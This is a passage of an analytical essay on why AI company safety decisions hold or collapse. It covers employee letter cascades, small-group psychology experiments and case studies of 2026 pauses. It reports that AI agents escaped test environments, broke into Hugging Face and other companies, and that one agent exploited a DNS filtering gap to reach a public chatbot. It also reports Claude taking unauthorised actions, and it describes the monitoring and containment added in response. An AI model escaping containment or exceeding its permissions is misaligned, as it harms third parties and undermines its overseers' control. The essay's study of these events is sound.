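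He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window but nobody joins, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

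The general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F[r(t)] is the share whose thresholds are at or below r(t). If 60% have joined so far, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined by the next step. The process stops when r(t) and F[r(t)] are equal. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably call the first radicals and the second solid citizens. Granovetter concludes that inferring what individuals want from what a crowd does is risky.

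An open letter with visible signatures fits this model well because everyone can see how many people have signed. Early signatories may lose their jobs if the board wins. Granovetter expects early strikers to face the same risk, and suggests that untenured teachers will have higher thresholds than tenured ones. As the list grows, signing becomes safer and refusing becomes more conspicuous. By the end, so few OpenAI employees had not signed that Altman could easily have identified them if he returned.

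Organisers sometimes say outright that a letter is meant to show people where others stand. In 2026, Google and OpenAI employees who supported Anthropic's refusal to the Department of War wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

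A board may not be able to stop a revolt by winning over one well-placed person. In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who occasionally join a little early or late, with an average error rate of about 3%. In groups of 100 with fairly low thresholds, averaging 25, only about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone without these errors. With the errors, all of them did, because someone eventually joined by chance and kept the cascade going. Groups of 1,000 got there even faster, but groups of 10 remained very unpredictable.

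OpenAI's workforce was much closer in size to the large groups, so once most employees were inclined to sign, one missing signature would probably not have saved the board. The company had far fewer top executives, so one executive's choice could matter a great deal.

### What the signatories said

If thresholds explain the letter, many people probably signed because they expected their colleagues to sign, including some who had little enthusiasm for Altman.

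Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, supported Altman's return almost entirely because she feared other people would leave without him. She testified for Musk's side at the trial. According to Sarkari Forms, she told the jury that she signed in support of Altman's return only because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to safety. She believed his return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate".

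While the signatures were coming in, research scientist Noam Brown made a similar argument in public, writing that the board would have no company to govern unless Altman and Brockman returned, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Sutskever, who also signed to save the company, told a court that his change of side was "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, Piedmont Exedra reports. The fear that OpenAI would fall apart was partly self-fulfilling, because that would happen only if its staff left, and each new signature gave the remaining employees more reason to worry.

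Other employees were thinking about money. One told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that employees stood to lose millions of dollars and their equity, according to DailyAI. Wccftech reported that some felt pressured to sign.

These statements are consistent with a cascade but do not prove one. Campbell was recalling her motives two and a half years later, Brown was campaigning, and several of the other employees were anonymous. If nearly every employee had been willing to sign alone, out of loyalty or concern for their shares, the finished letter would have looked the same. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know when each person signed and what they could see at the time. The model also gives every signature equal influence, although Sutskever's surely influenced more people than a new recruit's.

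Campbell had hoped that safety work would be protected, but it was not. She told the jury she worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. According to The Mendocino Voice, she left after learning at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving her team, which worked on the risks of AGI.

### Should a board listen to a revolt?

The letter, which this account has so far treated as an obstacle to the board, could instead be seen as a warning that the board had made a mistake. The management adviser Ram Charan leans towards this view in *The Real Lessons of OpenAI Are About Talent*. He writes that he could not recall an earlier case of employees with rare skills taking power from the board of a multibillion-dollar organisation and winning. But he blames the directors, accusing them of "flawed judgment" and of surprising people they needed.

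Aghion and Tirole's model gives this reading some support. A poorly informed board benefits from following better-informed subordinates if their interests are close enough to its own. OpenAI's employees worked with Altman and knew more than the independent directors about which projects depended on him. A board should at least ask why several hundred knowledgeable people think its decision is disastrous.

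However, most employees had not seen the evidence against Altman, and their shares gave them interests that a nonprofit board was supposed to set aside. Their signatures were also not independent. In Granovetter's crowd, 99 of the 100 rioters join because other people already have, so the size of the riot shows very little about how many would have acted alone. Directors would learn more about what staff think from a secret ballot, or from private interviews in which people explain their reasons, than from a list of names.

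The letter was better evidence about whether OpenAI could function. Ann Skeet, an ethicist at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, defended the dismissal in *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (2023), but accepted that OpenAI could neither do research nor deploy its results if most of its staff quit or its funding ran short. Directors can reasonably back down for that reason, even if they still think they were right. But their decision has then failed to hold, and they could have found out much about whether staff would quit or funding would run short before they voted.

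### When staff want more caution

In 2026, AI company employees also used open letters to press for caution. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies.

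Support was much thinner than in 2023 as a share of staff. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the first evening that used LinkedIn for the size of each workforce:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The letter was also easier to sign because it did not threaten anyone or ask any company to slow down immediately. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both their companies endorsed it. Zvi praises the wording because people could support the letter without agreeing that a slowdown was already necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that it was "softpedaling". People are more willing to sign a milder letter, but their signatures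 are then weaker evidence of what they would do in a dispute.

The signatories appealed to the government because each company hesitates to slow down while its rivals continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would gain if they cooperated. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The companies can therefore wait for one another, much as employees do before signing a letter.

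The letter is encouraging but limited evidence for a board considering a safety decision. It shows that influential people inside the company have publicly accepted that slowing down might become necessary, but not that they would defend a particular pause or give up pay to keep it in force.

Some safety researchers resigned in autumn 2026 to press for caution. A resignation is harder to dismiss than words alone because the person gives up a job. But a few departures do not empty a company, so they put less pressure on it than the 2023 threat did. They also remove people who would probably have been among the first to support a cautious board. Sarkari Forms reports that about half of Campbell's team left OpenAI instead of taking another job there.

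### What weakens a cascade

A board has the best chance of preventing a revolt before it announces its decision, when nobody has publicly taken a side. The private support of the top executives is worth securing first, because they are a small group and other employees watch them. Agreeing to take a job is not enough. Murati agreed to become interim chief executive, but by Toner's account she was still waiting to see who would win. The directors could have asked her to defend the dismissal publicly and to stay if it proved unpopular. Every such conversation risks a leak, which is why OpenAI's board avoided them. But if the people a board depends on refuse, the board learns before acting that its decision will probably fail.

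A credible successor addresses the fear of collapse that motivated Campbell and Brown. Employees who expect the company to survive have less reason to leave, and each one who stays gives the others more reason to expect the same. The successor needs to have the staff's trust already and to remain in charge, whereas OpenAI's board replaced its first choice after two days.

Protecting the employees' share sale would have removed another motive for signing. The directors might have waited about two weeks for the sale to close, although that would have given Altman longer to discover their plan, and employees who have been paid for their shares can better afford to quit. Alternatively, because the board could not guarantee the sale itself, the directors could have asked the buyers to promise in writing to complete it under a new chief executive. That promise would not have directly addressed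 Campbell's concern about safety, but she was afraid that her colleagues would leave for Microsoft, and some of them would have had less reason to go with the promise in place.

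## What does pressure do to judgement in a small group?

Staff and investors put pressure on a board from outside, but directors also influence one another. A governing body typically has four to nine members, and psychologists have studied groups of about that size since the 1950s. Most of their participants were students with little to lose, so the experiments are better evidence of how a board's judgement can go wrong than of how often it does.

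### When everyone else agrees

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) tested how people judge the length of lines when each is "a minority of one against a unanimous majority". Each participant sat in a group whose members said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. Everyone else in the group secretly worked for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. The 123 participants repeated the error on 36.8% of those trials.

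In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 210 people. Each participant sat with five confederates who gave the wrong answer on six of ten line-judging trials. Everyone received 20 francs for attending, and about half the participants earned another franc for each correct answer. On those six trials, people gave the wrong answer 33% of the time without the bonus and 25% of the time with it. Almost nobody erred when the confederates were right, so the lines themselves were not hard to judge.

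The same participants then answered five political questions. Seventy-two percent of participants agreed that trade unions should have more power when the confederates said they should, compared with 29% when the confederates said they should not. Across the five questions, the confederates' answers shifted agreement by an average of 38 percentage points.

Larger payments might have reduced conformity further, but the evidence on how money affects conformity is inconsistent. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment with 90 participants, in which rewarding accuracy roughly halved conformity on an easy task and increased it on a hard one. People may rely more on others when they badly want to be right but cannot tell what the right answer is. If so, high stakes may not protect directors from conforming, because judging whether a model is too dangerous to release is much harder than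 judging which line is longer.

People conform much less when they have even one ally. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* reports that conformity fell by about 80% when a single confederate broke with the rest, which would bring Asch's figure down to roughly 7%. In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth said that the majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that even a mistaken challenger "liberates people".

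Two directors who share a doubt need to learn early that they agree. A chair can help by asking everyone to write down their view before anyone speaks. This may also show how firm a majority is. Simply Psychology reports that most people who gave in to Asch's confederates privately knew the group was wrong. A unanimous vote to halt a release may likewise include a director who only went along with the others and may give in to the staff a few days later.

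Unlike directors, Asch's participants could not discuss their judgements or ask the others for their reasons. They were also strangers, whereas directors may work together for years. This could make disagreement either riskier or more acceptable, and Franzen and Mader leave open which effect is stronger.

### Facts that only one person knows

Groups can also make bad decisions without anyone hiding an opinion. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four. In some groups, every student read all the information. In others, each student saw only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. The members of each of these groups still had all the information between them, and the instructions warned them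 that what they had read might differ.

When everyone had all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose candidate A, the better candidate, compared with only 18% of 38 groups when the facts were scattered among members. Discussion often strengthened the mistaken preference for candidate B. In one version of the experiment, 61% of the students preferred B before discussion and 75% did afterwards.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons. People mention facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. The second effect is a matter of arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact has probability p of mentioning it, and n people know it, the chance that somebody does is

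1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each director independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. On a board of seven, a fact that every director knows has a 92% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one director knows has a 30% chance. The gap is wider on larger boards, because the chance that a fact known to everyone comes up rises from 76% with four directors to 96% with nine.

Psychologists call it a hidden profile when the facts scattered among a group's members point to a better choice than the facts they all share. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all the facts. Groups did better when they discussed more of the unshared facts. *Information pooling* (Winquist and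 Larson, 1998) had found that decision quality depended on how much unshared information a group discussed, not on how much time it spent on facts everyone knew.

Disagreement before a discussion can help bring those facts out. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, had 135 groups of three students choose an airline pilot from four candidates. They first recorded each student's preference and used those preferences to form the groups.

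| What members thought before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had full information | 19 | 100% |

The second row is the most surprising, because nobody in those groups began with the right answer. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%. The members of one group that agreed from the start mentioned no information and just stated their preferences and chose the candidate they all liked. However, the difference between the first two rows is only just statistically significant, and assignment to groups could not be fully random.

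Experienced directors seem to do no better than students. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a similar task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. Of the 42 groups of three that reached a unanimous decision, only eight (19%) chose the best candidate. The task was easy with all the facts, as eight other board members who saw the complete profiles all picked the right candidate on their own.

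When at least two of the three members initially preferred the same candidate, their group chose that candidate in 29 of 35 cases. The participants were fairly confident in their decisions, but their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

These results also cast some doubt on how much disagreement helps. In seven of Coffeng and colleagues' groups, each member preferred a different candidate, so one member must have preferred the best one, yet none of these groups chose that candidate. Seven groups are too few to overturn the earlier result, and the board members faced harder conditions than the students. The board members had 15 minutes for discussion, while the students had no fixed limit. The students were also told that their colleagues held different information, and the board members were not.

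When a board considers a safety decision, one director might have heard about a security weakness from an engineer, and another might know which executives would resign. The chair can ask each director in turn what they know that the others may not, before anyone states a preference. If everyone has read the same briefing, as OpenAI's independent directors had with the unchecked memo of 2023, they may have little left to share, and the board needs other sources. Sharing information may be easier for directors who already know one another. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, reports an experiment in which groups that included people who knew one another solved a detective problem with scattered clues more often than groups of strangers did.

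Unlike these groups, a real board can adjourn and ask for more evidence. It also doesn't know whether a hidden profile exists. The experimenters made sure that one candidate was best, but directors may pool everything they know and still lack the decisive fact.

### Real and appointed dissenters

If disagreement is useful, a board that agrees too readily might appoint someone to argue the other side. The Catholic Church created such a role in 1587, the "devil's advocate", to argue against candidates for sainthood.

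Nemeth tested whether appointed dissent works as well as sincere dissent. In her first experiment, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), people considered how much compensation to award in an injury case. They believed they were exchanging messages with three others by computer, but the researchers had written the messages in advance. Some participants faced a dissenter who wanted a much larger award. Others read the same arguments from someone they knew had been told to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to consider both sides, while the devil's advocate led them to think of more arguments for their original view.

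*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who everyone knew believed what she was arguing. Participants discussed a management problem and then suggested solutions. Those who faced the real dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who faced any of the advocates, even though the script was the same each time. Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with a role-player because they know she cannot change her mind.

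Other researchers have found more value in appointed critics. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a review in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. These findings are compatible with Nemeth's if an appointed critic is better than none but worse than a sincere one. The studies also measured different things, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that a more creative solution is not necessarily a better one.

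Coffeng and colleagues had some groups of board members draw cards to decide who would speak for each candidate, and had others fill in a table of strengths and weaknesses. These procedures did not help. Three of the 21 groups that used one of them chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 that used neither. But members who used a procedure believed they had weighed the pros and cons more thoroughly, which could make a mistaken board harder to correct.

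A board can look for a sincere opponent instead. After abolishing the traditional devil's advocate, the Church invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. Directors thinking of halting a release could hear from the executive who most strongly believes the model is safe. They should expect some ill feeling, since the groups with a devil's advocate in *Uncovering hidden profiles* had more personal conflict. Such conflict may make a good decision harder to carry out, and directors facing a backlash will need to keep working together.

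### How a personal stake changes what people believe

Directors may own shares in the company or owe their position to its chief executive. Such interests can bias even a director who does not knowingly put them first.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments in which pairs of students negotiated over a lawsuit. One represented an injured motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other the driver. Both read the same documents from a real case and privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. The motorcyclists' side guessed about $14,500 more on average than the drivers' side. Since honest guesses paid best, the students had apparently come to believe different things about the same evidence.

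When students learned their roles before reading the documents, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Their stake seems to have affected how they took in the evidence more than how they judged it afterwards. Warning students about the bias did little good, because they tended to expect it in their opponents. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In that experiment, 4% of pairs who made a list failed to settle, compared with 35% of those who did not.

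Babcock and Loewenstein also found a similar pattern among experienced people with real money at stake. They surveyed teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which set salaries partly by comparison with nearby districts. Each side tended to choose comparison districts that favoured its own position.

A board cannot copy the most successful version of the experiment, because directors already know what they own when they read a safety report. It can have people without a stake, such as Anthropic's trustees or outside reviewers, read the report first, and it can ask directors to write down the weakest part of their own position before they vote. This request applies equally to a director with a public reputation for caution, who has something to lose if the model turns out to be harmless.

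The students were bargaining against each other, whereas directors share a duty to the company. The bias also depends on ambiguous evidence, so it can sway a board less when there is a clear test result than when the board is judging a chief executive's honesty.

### Having to answer for a decision

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and concluded that having to justify themselves makes decision-makers think harder only under certain conditions.

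Accountability encourages careful and self-critical thought when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how people reached their decision. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right.

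A board facing a backlash has already announced its decision, and hundreds of employees may have told the directors which answer they want. Some directors may adopt the staff's view to escape the pressure, while others may stop listening to valid criticism. Demanding an explanation at that point is therefore unlikely to improve the board's judgement, although outsiders may have other good reasons to demand one.

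Requiring directors to explain their reasoning can be useful if they know about it before they see the evidence. They could agree in advance that an independent expert will question each of them. The expert should not reveal their own opinion. Public minutes that name dissenters are a less certain remedy, because directors can often guess what the public or their largest investor would like to read.

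In most of these experiments, people expected a short conversation with a researcher they would never see again, whereas a director may face a lawsuit or lose their board seat. These higher stakes probably strengthen the wish to please others or defend oneself, but the experiments cannot show by how much.

### Groupthink

The best-known theory of bad group decisions comes from Irving Janis's *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of American foreign-policy failures such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can come to value agreement over a realistic look at the alternatives, especially if they are isolated from outsiders, under stress and led by someone who makes his preference known. They then keep doubts to themselves, pressure dissenters and mistake silence for consent.

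Several of the findings above fit parts of this account. Asch's participants kept quiet about what they saw, and Coffeng and colleagues cite Janis to explain why the board members they studied favoured facts that supported the majority. But the participants were not in close-knit groups under stress, so the results do not confirm the theory as a whole.

Janis chose his cases knowing how they had turned out, which makes it easy to find warning signs in the failures. Direct tests of his theory have given mixed results. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, found little experimental support for his central claim that closeness between members causes groupthink, but better evidence for some of his other conditions, such as a leader who pushes a preferred solution. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that much of the research relies on people's later ratings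 of how a group behaved. Someone who knows that a decision failed, and believes that failed groups suppress dissent, may remember less dissent than there was.

Boards should therefore be wary of diagnosing groupthink just because directors get along. A simpler and better-supported precaution is for the chair, or whoever first proposes a halt or a dismissal, to speak last. That will not help much if the others already know what this person thinks, as they often will on a board of four.

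### Clinging to a failing choice

The studies so far mostly concern people who yield too easily. A group can also stick to a failing course of action for too long, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive who invests research money in one of a company's two divisions. Some made the first investment themselves, while others were told a predecessor had made it. All of them then learned how the chosen division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it the most, about $13 million on average. They seem to have been trying to prove that their first choice was right.

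Later work broadly supports him. In the meta-analysis *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman and colleagues (2012) confirmed that people tend to put more into a failing course of action when they were responsible for starting it. In *Escalating Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, Whyte (1993) found that groups escalated their commitment more often and further than individuals did, so adding directors won't by itself prevent escalation.

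*Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that they were more likely to recognise losses on bad loans after their senior managers had changed. New managers may have been more willing to admit mistakes they had not made, but trouble at a bank may also have led it both to replace its managers and to recognise its losses.

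An AI company can escalate its commitment to a cautious decision as well as to a risky one. Executives who have spent a billion dollars on a training run may explain away an alarming test. Directors who have dismissed a chief executive for misleading them may ignore new evidence that he did not. A safety decision is supposed to give way to relevant evidence, even though ignoring it can look like firmness under pressure. Boards rarely get feedback as clear as the financial loss that Staw's students faced. If directors halt a release, they may never learn whether the model was dangerous, which makes it easier for them to keep believing they were right.

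One remedy is to have somebody who did not vote for the original decision review the evidence for keeping it. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people also escalated their commitment less when they expected to be judged on how they made a decision rather than how it turned out. Replacing all the directors would go further, but it could also undermine sound decisions. People feel less need to defend a choice they did not make, so a justified halt may lose its most determined supporters when the directors who ordered it leave.

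## Which AI company safety decisions have held, and which have not?

The groups in these experiments were finished once they had chosen, but a company has to keep its decision in force, sometimes for months, while people who lose out try to reverse it. Eight cases since 2019 allow a rough comparison of who made each decision, what the company gave up, who opposed it and how long it held.

### Two delays without resistance

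Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board that can require safety measures, including halting a release. Not For Private Gain quotes his 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, the committee asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. Kolter said the committee had met no pushback.

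Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that a governing body has delayed an AI model, though he was describing his own committee's work. Not For Private Gain called his account encouraging but noted that outsiders do not know when or why the committee used its power. Without those details, they cannot tell whether the delays lasted days or months, or what they cost.

The lack of pushback could mean either that OpenAI's managers take the committee so seriously that they comply at once, or that the committee asks only for delays they would accept anyway.

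The committee's questions may have mattered more than its two formal requests. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board with little information has little real authority. If managers have to wait for the committee's review, each request for data gives the directors information and time. But the members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

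It is also unclear whether anyone consulted the committee before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a particular evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures. If it had not, it could not have asked managers to halt the evaluations in response, even if they would have agreed.

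### OpenAI's two pauses

After the attack, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer while researchers ran smaller tests to check the safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended.

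OpenAI's new monitoring was expensive, using by the company's estimate about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. OpenAI also risked losing ground to Anthropic, which said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

However, Altman, the most powerful person at OpenAI, supported the pause. Axios reported that he called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter that summer. There is no public sign of an organised campaign against the pause.

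OpenAI announced on 28 August that it had restarted its largest run, ten days after disclosing that it was on hold. The hold had begun before that disclosure, so researchers may have finished the tests by the time of the restart announcement. Not For Private Gain was still concerned because OpenAI had not yet added safeguards for models with "Critical" abilities to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which was supposed to set them out before any model reached that level. Steven Adler, the former employee who had called for predictable pacing, told Fortune that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing" across the industry.

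On 20 September another OpenAI agent got out of its training environment. While working on an information-retrieval task, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and reached a public chatbot. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its latest models. It said it would not restart the affected run but would begin a new one with more alignment measures. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer service carried on as normal, so ordinary customers had little reason to object.

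That second escape, 23 days after the restart, suggests that the summer's containment work was incomplete. But detection had improved greatly. OpenAI had taken a week to realise its own models were behind the Hugging Face attack, whereas in September its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes.

The September pause ended on 1 October, after eleven days. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, its frontier training no longer has live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes address the fault that caused the pause, which is a good reason to think the pause held. But outsiders could not check this at the time, because OpenAI did not publish its detailed account of the new containment, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, until 23 October, three weeks after training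 resumed.

### Anthropic slows down

Anthropic's view that it did not need to slow down lasted about two weeks. By 1 September it had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Such criteria make it easier for staff to notice if managers end a slowdown early, and publishing the criteria and results would help outsiders notice too.

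On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects in areas such as alignment. Customers kept access to the existing models.

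The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a newly listed company might be expected to avoid bad news. But Amodei was not visibly defying his board or investors, and the public mood favoured caution. The Associated Press reported that pressure on the industry to slow down had grown in recent months.

The delay may also slow Anthropic less than its length suggests. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect and found that, in the median result, dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The group also estimated that Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research would have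 a larger effect if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

Amodei measures the six-week delay in terms of the race between companies, where it may matter more. A company could lose a good part of its lead even if the delay hardly changed when dangerous AI arrived. He also says the delay is meant to improve security and alignment, so a small effect on the arrival date does not make the decision a failure.

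If Lifland is roughly right, Anthropic has given up little of its research progress so far, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would do if it had more to lose. Amodei writes that the company has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less convinced. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not, and that sometimes circumstances force its decision.

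### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use is a harder test, because a powerful opponent punished the company for it.

Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025. It loosened its terms for national security work but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept similar wording. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which describes the court's opinion, reports that Anthropic refused on 26 February, a day before the deadline.

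The penalties followed within days. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors are also barred from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

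The department had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Lin struck down one designation on 27 August (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised military tasks. This ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

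Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that the law requires. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By then Anthropic's refusal had held for almost nine months, and the surviving designation remained in force.

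Several things made it easier for Anthropic to hold out than for OpenAI's directors in 2023. Anthropic's chief executive delivered the refusal, and employees across the industry supported it. Anthropic could also keep its limits without anyone else's cooperation. The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it could not hire Anthropic's staff to continue the work without the company's leaders, as Microsoft had offered to do with OpenAI's staff. The dispute did not cut Anthropic off from funding either. In November, investors paid $81 billion for its shares, about 400 times the value of the contract.

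Anthropic also had less to gain by giving in after the first penalties. The appeals court's majority thought the department could reasonably distrust how Anthropic might design Claude, and new contract wording would not necessarily remove that distrust.

The refusal limits the military's use of Claude but not its use of other companies' models. OpenAI has its own contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed it.

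### Two ethics bodies that failed

Technology companies set up outside groups to advise on AI well before the current disputes. Two of these groups are useful examples because opposition came from different directions.

Google announced an ethics council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to advise on matters such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google closed the council before it had met, telling the news site Vox on 4 April that the council could not work as Google had wanted "in the current environment".

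Google's managers created the council, but employees brought it down after nine days. Many of them objected to James because they thought she should not be judging the ethics of AI, and they were not asking for less caution about AI. Staff who care about responsible AI can therefore undo a safety measure if they distrust the people in charge of it. Google had apparently not checked how staff would react before it announced the names.

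Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In spring 2022 the board considered a limited trial in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers, and voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, publicly proposed developing Taser drones to stop school shootings.

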